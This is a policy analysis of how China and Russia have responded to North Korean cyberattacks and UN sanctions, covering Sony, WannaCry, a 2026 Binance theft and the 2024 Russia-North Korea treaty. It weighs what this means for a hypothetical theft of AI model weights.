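Sony is the only one of the four cases in which Washington is publicly known to have asked China for specific help. Segal's *Will China Pressure North Korea on the Sony Hack?* quotes an American official who wanted "a blocking action" to cripple North Korea's ability to carry out attacks. China Unicom, which ran North Korea's only internet link at the time, could have taken such action.

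Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi told his American counterpart, John Kerry, that China opposed all forms of cyberattack. The foreign ministry promised to handle the matter under the relevant laws and "according to the facts", as quoted by China Digital Times. But when reporters asked about helping to punish North Korea, a spokeswoman said Washington and Pyongyang needed to communicate directly, according to ChinaFile.

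*China's Position on the Sony Attack* (Wilson, 2015), a staff report for a US congressional commission, predicted that Beijing would not cooperate. China had suspended a joint working group on hacking in May 2014, after the FBI accused five Chinese military officers of spying on American companies. Its censors were also restricting coverage of the Sony attack, which suggested that the government was not preparing to condemn North Korea.

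China's reply on Binance was shorter. On 2 November 2026, a reporter from South Korea's Yonhap news agency asked the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, about a North Korean missile test and the FBI's finding on Binance. The exchange appears in *朝鲜是全球最大加密货币交易所遭黑客攻击的幕后黑手？* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. On the missile test, Mao said China had noted the reports and North Korea's statements about American, South Korean and Japanese military activity, and she called for a political solution. On Binance, she said only that China was not aware of the situation.

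Neither answer criticised North Korea, but the first acknowledged that something had happened. The FBI had published its finding two days earlier, and the question summarised it, so Mao almost certainly did not mean that she had never heard of the theft. The ministry often uses this phrase to avoid discussing a subject.

The next day Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported a denial from Kim Yo Jong, a senior North Korean party official and Kim Jong Un's sister. *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist* (2026) does not mention the FBI or its evidence. It quotes her complaint that the United States blindly links her country to cybercrime, and a warning that North Korea has "issues to reconsider" because of American hostility. She also called the accusation a grave political provocation, the phrase North Korea had used about WannaCry nine years earlier. An agency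 report of a foreign official's remarks is not a statement by the Chinese government, but this one gave its Chinese readers only one side of the dispute.

Russian coverage was similar. The state broadcaster RT called the North Korean connection "alleged" in the headline of *В ФБР заявили о якобы связи похитивших деньги у биржи Binance* (2026). State television's website also carried the denial, in Попов's *В КНДР отвергли обвинения в причастности ко взлому криптобиржи Binance* (2026), which quotes Kim Yo Jong as rejecting attempts to politicise cyber issues, an argument that Chinese and Russian diplomats also make. The business newspaper Kommersant (Коммерсантъ) adds in *Власти КНДР назвали провокацией обвинения в причастности к взлому Binance* (2026) that she hinted at an American motive by mentioning a plan to confiscate the stolen coins for a US government reserve.

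Kommersant also reported, fairly, that President Trump had cast doubt on the FBI's finding. On 31 October, the day of the FBI's announcement, Trump told reporters that the United States did not yet know whether North Korea was responsible, but would raise the theft with Pyongyang if it was. He also said he was not concerned, according to The Korea Times' *Trump says US will talk to N. Korea if it is behind Binance hack* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the same day that Trump remained open to a meeting with Kim.

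The US State Department took a firmer line a week later, calling on governments to work together and on all UN members to enforce existing sanctions. But South Korea, a US ally that North Korean hackers often attack, was cautious. A unification ministry official said Seoul had not begun to discuss sanctions over the theft because the facts were not fully established, according to The Korea Herald's *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (2026). Seoul's foreign ministry was reviewing possible measures but had not decided on any.

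### Why they don't blame North Korea

Chinese and Russian officials may doubt the American evidence. Such doubt was reasonable in the first weeks after WannaCry, since Miller was cautious in May 2017 and Schneier was still sceptical in June. It became harder to defend in September 2018, when American prosecutors published a 179-page complaint against the hacker Park Jin Hyok, describing email accounts, servers and code that connected WannaCry to the Sony and Bangladesh bank attacks. Neither China nor Russia is known to have changed its position in response.

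Doubt is a better excuse in the Binance case, because Mao would have gone further than the American president or the South Korean government if she had endorsed the FBI's finding on 2 November. Her answer is therefore weak evidence that Beijing was shielding anyone. A refusal to comment months later, after investigators had published their full case, would be stronger evidence.

Beijing may also want to protect a partner. That motive fits 2026, with Kim about to make a state visit, but it fits 2017 poorly. Relations were then at what Cheng Xiaohe of Renmin University called an "abnormal level". Two days after WannaCry appeared, North Korea fired a missile hours before Xi gave a major speech in Beijing. Cheng told Mozur and Perlez that if North Korea was responsible, the malware "harms and threatens China". China stayed silent anyway, which suggests that friendship was not its main reason.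 Wilson points out that China also refused to blame North Korea in 2010, when South Korea accused the North of sinking a warship and when the North shelled a South Korean island.

Embarrassment would explain Beijing's silence in 2017 better than affection for North Korea would. North Korean hackers had worked from Chinese cities and gone online through a Chinese state company. If Beijing had blamed them for locking Chinese universities' files, people would have asked why it had let them stay.

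China and Russia could fear setting a precedent whether their relations with Washington are good or bad. The FBI accuses Chinese and Russian hackers as well as North Korean ones, often with the same kinds of evidence. If Beijing accepted the FBI's word about Lazarus, it would have more trouble dismissing the FBI's charges against Chinese officers, and Moscow has the same problem.

But neither government objects to naming hackers when the hackers are American. In April 2025, police in Harbin, China, offered a reward for three people they accused of hacking the Asian Winter Games for the NSA. Qihoo 360 had earlier helped Chinese investigators blame the NSA for a break-in at a Chinese university. So China can trace attacks and is willing to name individuals publicly, but it avoids endorsing American accusations, especially against a neighbour.

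Of these explanations, the fear of precedent fits the widest range of cases, because it does not depend on relations with Kim or on how much damage China suffered. That fear would be stronger after a theft of AI weights, because American companies suspect China more than North Korea of wanting their models, and Chinese officials would expect to be accused next. But a spokesperson would say much the same thing whether the aim was to protect Kim, hide an embarrassment or avoid a precedent, so the public replies do not show which motive matters most.

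### What public silence can hide

Outsiders cannot tell what the police or the party are doing from a foreign ministry's refusal to blame North Korea. While Chinese police were investigating Ma Xiaohong, the government made no statement about her case for a year. The 2025 arrest of the IT worker became public through foreign reports rather than a Chinese announcement.

Beijing also has good reasons to complain in private. Kim could then restrain his hackers without appearing to give in, and China would not seem to be working for the FBI. A public accusation would weaken China's influence over the hackers somewhat, and would probably prompt a public denial.

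Two developments after WannaCry are consistent with a quiet warning, but both have more ordinary explanations. North Korea is not known to have released another worm on that scale, perhaps because WannaCry made very little money compared with robbing an exchange. The Chilbosan Hotel in Shenyang reportedly closed within about a year, but reports attributed the closure to UN measures and foreign pressure. Mozur and Perlez reported that hackers were moving from China to Southeast Asia, where governments watched them less closely. That suggests Chinese surveillance bothered them, though the moves were also meant to protect their operations in case of war.

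The Sony case is similarly ambiguous. The December 2014 outage came within days of the United States asking for a blocking action. There is no evidence that China cut the cable, and an attack by outsiders is at least as likely. But if Chinese officials had cut it, they would have had good reason to keep quiet.

Private pressure is easy to imagine, so it should count as evidence of cooperation only if it has some visible effect. The 2024 tip about the four IT teams had no known effect. By July 2025, new IT workers were visibly having trouble entering China, even though no spokesperson had announced it.

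After a theft of model weights, China's foreign ministry would probably again say that it was not aware of the situation. American officials would learn more from whether the operators in Shenyang stopped logging in, whether their Chinese landlord lost his licence, and whether Chinese police asked for technical details that only someone planning a search would need. Most of these signs would take days or weeks to appear. Trump's response to the Binance theft also suggests that Washington might treat a theft of weights as something to discuss with Kim, as China recommended after the Sony attack. Beijing would then feel less pressure to act.

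## Security Council agreement on North Korea and its collapse

China and Russia avoid blaming North Korea for hacking, but between 2006 and 2017 they voted ten times with the United States to sanction it for nuclear and missile tests. Those votes are the strongest precedent for great powers jointly restraining a partner. The cooperation broke down in 2022, when China and Russia vetoed an eleventh round of sanctions. In 2024, Russia shut down the UN body that monitored the earlier sanctions.

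### What the resolutions required

The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea after the country's first nuclear test, in October 2006. They mainly covered weapons, nuclear and missile parts, and luxury goods. By the end of 2017 the Council had restricted most of the country's trade, largely through three resolutions passed in under five months.

| Resolution | What prompted it | Main new restrictions |
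|---|---|---|
| 2371 (5 August 2017) | Two tests of intercontinental missiles in July | No exports of coal, iron, lead or seafood |
| 2375 (11 September 2017) | Sixth nuclear test, on 3 September | Refined fuel capped at 2 million barrels a year; no textile exports; almost no new permits for workers abroad |
| 2397 (22 December 2017) | Another intercontinental missile test, on 28 November | Refined fuel capped at 500,000 barrels a year and crude oil at 4 million; no exports of food, machinery, electrical equipment or wood; workers abroad to go home within 24 months |

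North Korea had imported about 4.5 million barrels of refined fuel in 2016, so the December cap removed nearly nine-tenths of its legal supply. The crude oil limit was much looser. It roughly matched what China already sent through a pipeline from Dandong, so Beijing could vote for it without cutting off North Korea.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397* (2017) required suppliers to report their deliveries of refined fuel to North Korea every 30 days. When the total reached 95 per cent of the cap, a UN official would tell all suppliers to stop deliveries. But the total included only the deliveries that governments reported, so it left out smuggled fuel.

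Resolution 2397 might apply to stolen model weights carried into North Korea on a drive, but it doesn't clearly cover weights sent over a cable. It bans sending North Korea "industrial machinery", which it defines by customs codes 84 and 85, and those codes also cover hard disks and memory drives. On a strict reading, Chinese customs officers who found a courier taking a drive from Shenyang to Pyongyang would have to seize it, and could destroy it. China could object that a pocket-sized drive isn't industrial machinery.

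In paragraph 28, the Council promised that it "will take action to restrict further the export" of petroleum to North Korea if the country tests another nuclear weapon or intercontinental missile. China and Russia voted for that too.

### Why Beijing agreed in 2017

North Korea's tests had become a problem for China itself. The September nuclear test shook buildings in Chinese border towns hours before Xi addressed an international summit in Xiamen.

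The United States was also threatening war. In August 2017 Trump promised "fire and fury" if North Korea kept making threats, and Beijing had good reason to fear a conflict on its border. Sanctions gave Beijing a way to show Washington an alternative to war.

The United States also used economic incentives and threats to win China's cooperation. In April, Trump publicly offered China a better trade deal if it solved the North Korean problem. In June, the US Treasury acted against the Bank of Dandong. The day after the Council passed Resolution 2375, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin threatened to cut China off from the dollar system if it did not comply. Nine days later, Trump signed an order that let the Treasury punish foreign banks for handling North Korean trade.

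These pressures overlapped, so it is hard to say which mattered most. China suspended North Korean coal imports in February 2017, before most of the American threats, which suggests that Beijing was already annoyed with Kim. But an earlier UN cap limited how much coal China could buy that year anyway.

### How far China and Russia complied

At first China complied with the sanctions more than many sceptics expected. According to its customs figures, imports from North Korea fell 92 per cent, from about $2.6 billion in 2016 to about $210 million in 2018. Chinese exports to North Korea fell by only a third in 2018, to about $2.2 billion, because many ordinary goods were still legal.

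North Korea therefore had to get about $2 billion that year from sources other than its recorded exports to China. These could have included smuggling, workers' pay and stolen cryptocurrency, so the sanctions may have made hacking more important to Kim.

The customs figures also make China's compliance look better than it was. One government told the Panel of Experts, the UN body that monitored the sanctions, that North Korea had exported 3.7 million tonnes of coal between January and August 2019, mostly by transferring it at sea to Chinese barges. The coal was worth about $370 million, more than the total value of North Korean goods that Chinese customs recorded that year.

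Russia told the UN that the number of North Koreans with valid work permits had fallen by 62 per cent during 2018, from 30,023 to 11,490. China said it had sent home more than half of its North Korean workers but didn't say how many. Both countries still had North Korean workers after the December 2019 deadline, some of them on student or tourist visas. Tens of thousands work in China today.

Enforcement had begun to weaken well before that deadline. In May 2018 Trump complained that China's border with North Korea had become "more porous". In July the United States asked the Council's sanctions committee to declare that North Korea had exceeded its fuel cap by transferring oil between ships at sea. The committee can act only if all fifteen Council members agree, and China and Russia blocked the request. In December 2019, days before the workers' deadline, China and Russia proposed cancelling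 it.

By the spring of 2018, Kim had stopped testing and had visited Xi in Beijing, so China had less to fear from him. The United States was also preparing tariffs on Chinese goods, so Beijing could no longer expect much reward for its help.

### The double veto of May 2022

North Korea began testing intercontinental missiles again in 2022, and the United States asked the Council to make the fuel cuts it had promised in paragraph 28. According to *DPRK (North Korea)* (2022) by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, the first draft circulated to the full Council would have halved the oil limits. The final draft would have cut them by a quarter, to 3 million barrels of crude and 375,000 of refined fuel a year. On 26 May thirteen members voted for it, and China and Russia vetoed it. FOX 29's *China and Russia veto new UN sanctions on North Korea* (2022) calls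 this the first serious split among the permanent members over North Korean sanctions.

The draft would also have put Lazarus on the UN sanctions list, two months after the Axie Infinity theft. It called on every country to stop North Koreans from using its territory for malicious hacking, for example by sending the hackers home and closing businesses associated with them.

Washington would have wanted that text in force in the Shenyang case, but it would have added less than it seems to. The UN had already sanctioned Lazarus's parent agency, and the new passage on hackers only "called on" governments to act. Negotiators had also clarified that the measures it listed were examples, so each government could choose its own.

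The veto is weak evidence of what China and Russia thought of the hacking provisions. Security Council Report found strong support for the provisions among Council members, but the two governments opposed any new sanctions and barely discussed the text. They apparently skipped the last round of negotiations. Both said they would accept a statement by the Council's president, which would not have imposed sanctions.

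The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Tightening Sanctions Regime* summarises their explanations. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said North Korea had taken steps to reduce tension in 2018 but the United States had not reciprocated. He also complained about American cooperation on nuclear submarines, which was unrelated to North Korea. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said nobody could expect Pyongyang to disarm in return for promises without guarantees. Japan's ambassador replied that the Council was undermining its credibility, given what it had unanimously agreed in 2017.

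At a General Assembly debate two weeks later, an American diplomat said he hoped the vetoes did not reflect the partnership between China and Russia, according to DW's *In landmark UN meeting, China and Russia defend veto*. A Chinese diplomat called his country's vote "entirely reasonable and justified".

### Losing the Panel of Experts

The existing sanctions remained in force after the 2022 veto, and the Panel of Experts continued to operate. The Council had created the panel in 2009 and renewed it unanimously every year. Its eight experts included one from each permanent member of the Council, so a Chinese and a Russian expert took part in its investigations.

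In 2019 the Panel estimated that North Korea had stolen up to $2 billion from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. In March 2024 it reported that it was investigating 58 suspected attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. One government told the Panel that hacking brought in about half of North Korea's foreign currency. China and Russia did not have to endorse these findings, but they were harder to dismiss than the FBI's because they came from a UN panel that included Chinese and Russian nationals.

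On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. Russia's representative called the Panel's work biased and said it consisted of "analysing newspaper headlines" and poor-quality photographs, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. Russia also wanted the sanctions themselves to expire unless the Council renewed them. The American representative said Russia cast the veto because the Panel had started to report on Russia's own violations. South Korea's representative said the veto was almost like destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. By then Russia was buying North Korean munitions for its war in Ukraine.

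China took a less hostile position and abstained, which let it avoid voting against either Russia or the Panel. Its representative said sanctions should not be "set in stone" and asked members to consider Russia's proposal, but did not attack the Panel. At a later General Assembly debate, China apparently hoped that the Council could still agree to extend the Panel's mandate, according to UN News' *General Assembly debates Russia’s veto of DPR Korea sanctions panel*.

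When the Panel closed on 30 April 2024, it was still investigating 97 suspected attacks on cryptocurrency companies, worth about $3.6 billion.

### A monitoring team without China and Russia

In October 2024 eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea. The members are the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. The team's steering committee held its first meeting in Washington in February 2026, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2026).

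The team can write more freely than the Panel could, because no Chinese or Russian expert can object to a draft. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia.

But the team has no mandate from the Security Council. The Panel could send a government questions on the UN's behalf and publish the answer, or report that it had received none. China often replied that it had found no evidence of a violation, which helped little but put its position on record. Beijing can ignore the team's questions more easily, as it appears to have done with the 2024 tip about the four IT teams. The Chinese police have phone records, bank records and tenancy agreements that the team will never see.

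France argues that the team has a legal basis, because a 2016 resolution asks countries to share information about breaches. Russia told the Council in April 2026 that anything the team publishes is "entirely illegitimate", according to the UN transcript *Non-proliferation/Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2026). North Korea's UN mission called the team "recklessly formed", as Reuters' *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says* (2026) reports. Those reactions were predictable, and a bigger problem for the team is that some Council members seem to give it less weight than they would a UN body, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

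### Hacking on the Council's agenda in 2025 and 2026

The Council has given hacking little public attention since the Panel closed. In January 2026, the eleven governments presented the monitoring team's report on hacking and IT workers at their own event at UN headquarters, not at a Council meeting.

The Council held an open meeting on North Korea on 30 April 2026. Britain's representative said increasingly sophisticated cybercrime was paying for North Korean missiles, but the main evidence concerned coal. James Byrne, who runs the Open Source Centre, a London research group, showed satellite images of ships loading in North Korean ports. One ship had broadcast a false position in open water while loading coal at Wonsan. The American representative said much of the coal and iron ore went to China. Washington had asked the sanctions committee in December to blacklist seven other ships, but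 the committee had not decided by the April meeting.

In August the committee still had no chair for 2026 because Council members could not agree on how to divide such posts. In November, the month after the Binance theft, the Council's schedule on North Korea listed only closed consultations on the committee's regular 90-day report, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)*.

American officials do not seem to expect much from the Council either. In its appeal after the Binance theft, the State Department mentioned only existing UN sanctions. According to The Korea Herald, it also told a South Korean reporter that "coordinated unilateral sanctions" were a strong tool. The United States and its allies each impose these sanctions themselves, so they don't need a vote from China or Russia.

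### Relations with Washington, or the kind of threat?

One explanation for the collapse is that China and Russia help restrain North Korea when they get on well enough with the United States. Another is that they help when North Korea does something that frightens them.

| Date | What North Korea had done | American relations with China and Russia | Result in the Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | First nuclear test | Fairly good with both | Unanimous sanctions |
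| September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test | Tense with China, bad with Russia | Unanimous sanctions |
| May 2022 | Intercontinental missile tests | Bad with China, very bad with Russia | Both veto |
| March 2024 | Missile tests, arms sales to Russia | Slightly better with China, very bad with Russia | Russia vetoes, China abstains |
| November 2026 | Binance theft | Better with both | No known action |

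Russia voted for Resolution 2375 in 2017 even though its relations with the United States were poor. That summer, Congress had passed new sanctions on Russia, and Moscow had ordered the United States to remove hundreds of its diplomatic staff. The recent improvement in relations has not restored cooperation, though a few months may be too short a test.

The threat cannot explain everything either. An intercontinental missile test in November 2017 led to unanimous sanctions, but further tests in 2022 led to two vetoes, despite the written promise in paragraph 28. The missiles were no less dangerous in 2022, but Washington was no longer threatening war, the United States had imposed tariffs on China despite its help in 2017, and Russia was fighting in Ukraine.

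A combination of the two explanations fits best. North Korean nuclear tests worried China and Russia enough that they were willing to act, and American pressure made refusal risky, especially for China. They stopped cooperating when they became less worried and had less to gain from helping Washington.

If relations matter more, an AI agreement would be least reliable in a crisis between the great powers, when a theft might also be most dangerous. A clause like paragraph 28, which promises a later decision, would then help little. The governments would do better to agree in advance on what police will do in the first few hours, since even the Council's quick response to the September 2017 test took eight days.

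If the kind of threat matters more than relations with Washington, a sufficiently alarming AI model might bring China and Russia back into agreement on North Korea, even during a quarrel with the United States. Hacking alone has not done so, and the Council has passed no resolution aimed at North Korean hackers in nine years of cryptocurrency thefts.

The theft of a model would also be harder to prove to China and Russia than a nuclear test. Earthquake monitors in many countries detected each test within minutes, and North Korea then proudly announced it, so China and Russia did not have to take an American agency's word. North Korea would deny stealing the weights, and much of the evidence would come from the FBI and the company that lost them.

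## Russia as a second patron since the 2024 treaty

When China voted for the 2017 sanctions, North Korea had no other major patron. Russia had voted for them too, and by 2022 it accounted for only 0.2 per cent of North Korea's trade. Then Russia's invasion of Ukraine left it short of artillery shells. On 19 June 2024 Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un signed a treaty in Pyongyang that made their countries allies. If China now pressed Kim to give up a stolen AI model, he could ask Moscow for help.

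### What the treaty promises

TRANSCEND Media Service's *Full Text of Russia-North Korea Strategic Agreement* (2024) translates the treaty's 23 articles into English. Article 4 requires each party to immediately provide military and other assistance "with all means at its disposal" if another state attacks the other party and puts it in a state of war. The Stimson Center traces this wording to North Korea's 1961 treaty with the Soviet Union, apart from a new reference to the UN Charter. The assistance must also comply with both countries' laws, which gives each government some room to hold back. Like China's similar promise, Article 4 would not cover an arrest or a raid on a server room.

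In Article 10 of the treaty, Russia and North Korea agree to encourage joint research in fields including space, biology, peaceful nuclear energy, artificial intelligence and information technology. The Russian news agency Interfax lists the same fields in its summary of the text, *Russia-N. Korea strategic partnership treaty aims to protect int'l justice*. A Russian institute that helped North Koreans run a large AI model could therefore present the work as ordinary cooperation under the treaty, despite the UN limits on technical cooperation.

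Two other articles could in theory help an investigation into stolen weights. Article 17 covers cooperation against money laundering and the financing of weapons of mass destruction, which fairly describes what North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts involve. Under Article 18, on information security, the parties exchange information to detect and investigate computer crime. But the two countries made these commitments to each other, and North Korea will not ask Russian police to investigate North Korean intelligence.

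Article 16 would be more useful to the thieves. In it, Russia and North Korea agree to oppose unilateral sanctions, not to apply them to each other, and to reduce the effect of anyone else's. They also agree to limit the spread of information that other countries could use to impose them. If the FBI asked for the records of a Russian server that it believed held a stolen model, Moscow could cite Article 16 as a reason to refuse, because American sanctions often follow findings of that kind.

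Article 5 of the 2024 treaty could make it harder for Russia to join an AI agreement. It bars each party from making agreements with third states that are directed against the other's security or "other key interests". A general ban on stealing model weights would probably be compatible with that, but a clause about North Korean hackers might not be.

The treaty took effect on 4 December 2024, according to Interfax's *Russia-N. Korea Treaty of Comprehensive Strategic Partnership takes effect* (2024). It has no end date, but either side can leave with a year's notice.

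### What each side has supplied

The arms trade began in the second half of 2023, before the treaty. The most detailed accounts are the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) and *Strategic Opportunism* (2026), a study by the Polish research institute PISM. The evidence is much better for some transfers than for others.

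| Transfer | Estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shells and rockets to Russia | 4.2 to 5.8 million by March 2025; up to 15 million by February 2026 | Ship movements and satellite images confirm the trade, but the counts vary widely |
| Ballistic missiles to Russia | At least 248 | Investigators identified North Korean wreckage in Ukraine; the total comes from South Korean military intelligence |
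| Troops to Russia | About 16,000 since October 2024 | Both governments acknowledged the deployment in April 2025 |
| Workers to Russia | 15,000 to 50,000 | Russian visa figures show a large rise, but the total is uncertain |
| Refined oil to North Korea | More than 1 million barrels from March to October 2024 | Satellite images of tankers at a Russian terminal |
| Air defence to North Korea | At least one Pantsir vehicle and one to three naval versions | An unnamed government reported the vehicle |
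| Jamming equipment and missile data to North Korea | Unknown | Each claim rests on an unnamed government |
| Fighter aircraft to North Korea | None confirmed | Reports of an offer |
| Help with a nuclear-powered submarine | Unknown | Suspicion only |

The evidence is strongest for missiles. Conflict Armament Research, a British group that examines weapons recovered from battlefields, found Korean characters on parts of one missile that hit Kharkiv in January 2024. Another missile carried the number 113, which may stand for 2024 in North Korea's calendar. If so, Russia fired it within months of its manufacture.

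Russia issued 36,413 visas to North Koreans in 2025, including 35,839 for students, according to Russian data cited by PISM. It is unlikely that so many North Koreans went to Russia to study in one year, and PISM thinks the visas are a way around the UN ban on North Korean labour.

Russia has also given North Korean banks a way to make payments. One of the governments behind the monitoring team says North Korea has held rouble accounts since November 2023 at a bank in South Ossetia, a region of Georgia that Russia controls. Korea Kwangson, a North Korean bank for which Ma Xiaohong's company in Dandong had moved dollars, uses these accounts. So a bank that once needed front companies in China now has an alternative, though only in roubles.

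In *North Korea's military partnership with Russia has consequences far beyond Ukraine*, Lee (2026) describes North Korea as Russia's emerging "reserve arsenal" and potentially its reserve army. But in November 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence said that North Korea had suspended shipments of missiles and shells and delayed sending more troops, allegedly because of a remark by Andrei Rudenko, a Russian deputy foreign minister, about easing tension between the two Koreas. In *North Korea closes its skies to Russian military transport planes*, Zoria (2026) adds the agency's claim that Kim gave the order himself.

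Ukraine has an interest in publicising a quarrel between its enemies. Meduza's *Ukrainian intelligence says North Korea has stopped sending troops and missiles* (2026) notes that official sources in Moscow and Pyongyang mention no disagreement. That same week, Bremer (2026) reported a sign of closer ties in *Russia, North Korea signed agreement on protecting classified information*. Russia's security service, the FSB, and North Korea's State Intelligence Bureau had agreed to protect each other's secrets, up to Russia's highest level of classification. The two reports could both be true, since governments can argue about diplomacy while their spies cooperate.

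### Would Kim pay Russia with stolen weights?

Russia is probably in North Korea's debt. PISM cites a 2025 study that valued North Korea's arms deliveries at between $5.6 billion and $9.8 billion, and the food, oil and military equipment it received in return at between $457 million and $1.19 billion. Even using the lowest estimate for the arms and the highest for the return, North Korea had received about 21 cents for every dollar of weapons. The study may have missed cash payments and technical advice, but these would have to be worth billions of dollars to close the gap.

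So Kim might offer a stolen AI model for something that Russia has been reluctant to provide, since he would not need one to get another air defence vehicle. PISM suggests that Russia may not want to help with intercontinental missiles, because North Korea could one day use them to threaten Russia. A stolen model might also become more useful to Kim after the war in Ukraine, when Russia would need fewer shells and he would have to find something else to sell.

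Russia has its own AI companies, including Yandex and Sberbank, which makes a model called GigaChat. Western export controls make it hard for them to buy the many thousands of advanced chips needed to train a frontier model. Running a trained model takes far fewer chips, so stolen weights would give Russia a frontier model that it could not easily train itself.

But open-weight models offer the same shortcut for free. T-Bank, a Russian bank, has already built models on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. A stolen model's only advantage would be a few months' lead over the best free one. A Russian company would gain little from that, and might worry about selling a product based on stolen American technology.

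Russian intelligence and the armed forces would have more use for a stolen American model. They could run it on secret material without its developer watching, and an unreleased model might find software flaws that no free model can. Russia's spies are probably better placed than North Korea's to steal such a model themselves, but buying a copy would be cheaper, and the Americans would blame Pyongyang if they traced the break-in.

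### Computing power and expertise from Russia

Russia could also give North Korea access to AI. It could easily spare the sixteen chips in the earlier two-server example, and probably the few hundred that a hundred hackers would need for long tasks. If the servers stayed in Russia, North Korea would not have to smuggle hardware or rely on its own electricity, and the machines would be outside the jurisdiction of Chinese police.

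If Kim asked Russia for computing power to run a stolen model, he would in effect be giving Russia the model, because whoever runs the servers can copy the weights. He might accept that, since Russia's copy would not stop him from using his own. But once Russia had a copy, it would have less reason to keep the servers available to him.

Transfers of expertise are harder to trace than transfers of hardware. In May 2024 a North Korean delegation led by Ri Chung Gil, the head of the country's science and technology commission, visited the Russian Academy of Sciences and Skolkovo, a technology park outside Moscow. PISM thinks the visit may reflect interest in advanced civilian and military technology, and that university exchanges may have served as cover for sending IT specialists to Russian companies. No public evidence shows that Russia has given North Korea AI chips, model weights or help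 with running a large model.

PISM also lists cases from 2025 in which North Korean hackers seemed to share tools or infrastructure with the Russian groups Qilin, Medusa and Gamaredon. Qilin and Medusa are criminal businesses that let other hackers use their ransomware for a share of the proceeds, so the North Koreans may just have been customers. A link to Gamaredon would matter more, because Ukraine says the group's members work for the FSB.

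Russia also has reason to be careful about what it teaches North Koreans. North Korean hackers broke into a Russian missile company in 2021 or 2022, and PISM writes that Moscow may fear further theft of military technology through its universities. Letting North Koreans query an AI model on a Russian server would reveal less than training them to build a model.

### What a second patron does to Chinese threats

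The pressure that a Chinese threat puts on Kim depends roughly on three things:

P = p × D × (1 − s)

D is the damage North Korea would suffer if China carried out its threat and nobody helped, s is the share of that damage Russia could offset, and p is the chance Kim sees of China carrying out the threat. The scores below are made up.

| Chinese threat | p | D | s | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop most trade, with no second patron | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
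| Stop most trade, with Russian help available | 0.05 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Slow lorries at the border, with Russian help available | 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the second row, Russia replaces only a tenth of what North Korea loses, but the pressure falls by more than half. Most of the fall comes from a lower p, because Beijing is less likely to cut trade if it thinks Kim would respond by moving closer to Moscow, and Kim knows this.

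Some evidence suggests that China does think this way. According to PISM, North Korea used Russian support to strengthen its bargaining position with Beijing, which restored high-level contacts in 2025 to protect its influence. During Kim's state visit to Beijing in December 2026, he and Xi agreed to defend their countries' sovereignty and security through close communication, according to The Korea Times' *Kim, Xi agree on jointly defending sovereignty, security in Beijing talks* (2026). Chinese police could hardly raid a North Korean intelligence team in the weeks after the visit without embarrassing Xi.

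But p is low more because of China than Russia. China had always been unwilling to risk a collapse on its border, and Kim could have guessed in 2017 that it would not stop all trade. The third row of the table is more encouraging for Washington. Extra customs checks at Dandong would be easy to start and stop, so Kim would take the threat of them seriously, and the table gives this threat twice the effect of the much larger one.

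PISM notes that Russia did not respond when the United States abducted Venezuela's president and attacked Iran, which gave North Korea more reason to doubt that Russia would defend it. If the Ukrainian account of November's quarrel is right, Kim was less able than usual to rely on Russia when he arrived in Beijing on 1 December, and China had more influence over him than it had had for some time.

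### How far North Korea depends on China

The trade figures are the best argument that China still holds the advantage. In 2025 North Korea exported $468.59 million in goods and imported $2.66 billion, and China accounted for 98.2 per cent of the combined trade, according to South Korean data in The Korea Times' *N. Korea's exports hit 8-year high in 2025* (2026). That leaves about $56 million for all other countries. If China cut its trade with North Korea by a quarter, they would have to increase theirs about fourteenfold to make up for it.

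The $56 million figure is probably too low. Russia reported $52.9 million in trade with North Korea for just the first five months of 2024 and has published less trade data since. The figures also exclude weapons and smuggled goods. The Korea Institute for Defence Analyses estimated that arms exports could have earned North Korea up to $19.2 billion, but PISM thinks this is probably too high because it relies on market prices and much of the trade was probably barter. The 2025 study's highest estimate of what North Korea received in return, $1.19 billion, equals only about six months of Chinese exports to North Korea at the 2026 rate.

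China's lead is also growing. AsiaOne's *Busy bridge traffic shows importance of Chinese trade to North Korea* (2026) reports two-way trade of $2.53 billion in the first ten months of 2026, on course to pass the 2019 total of $2.79 billion. In late November, satellite images showed dozens of heavy lorries near the new bridge at Dandong, while a road bridge to Russia that had opened in September carried only a handful of vehicles.

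How much Russia could replace depends on the goods.

- **Fuel:** South Korea's spy agency thinks that North Korea imported more than seven times its UN allowance of refined oil from China and Russia in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026). That would be over 3.5 million barrels. PISM cites an estimate of up to 2.37 million from Russia in the sixteen months to June 2025, or about 1.8 million a year, so Russia may already supply around half.
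- **Food:** Russian data show 32,600 tonnes of farm products sent between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2025, though South Korean intelligence suspects several times as much. China sent 47,900 tonnes of wheat flour alone in the first ten months of 2026. Russia grows enough grain to fill much of that gap if it chose to.
- **Manufactured goods:** Joung Eun-lee of the Korea Institute for National Unification told Reuters that China can supply nearly everything North Korea needs, from consumer goods to vehicles. Russia can't, and it imports many of these things from China itself.

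Stolen cryptocurrency helps Kim pay China but does not make him less dependent on it. North Korea's trade deficit with China was $2.19 billion in 2025. The Binance theft could cover that deficit for a year or more if the launderers managed to spend the coins, but Kim would still need someone to sell him lorries, phones and machine parts.

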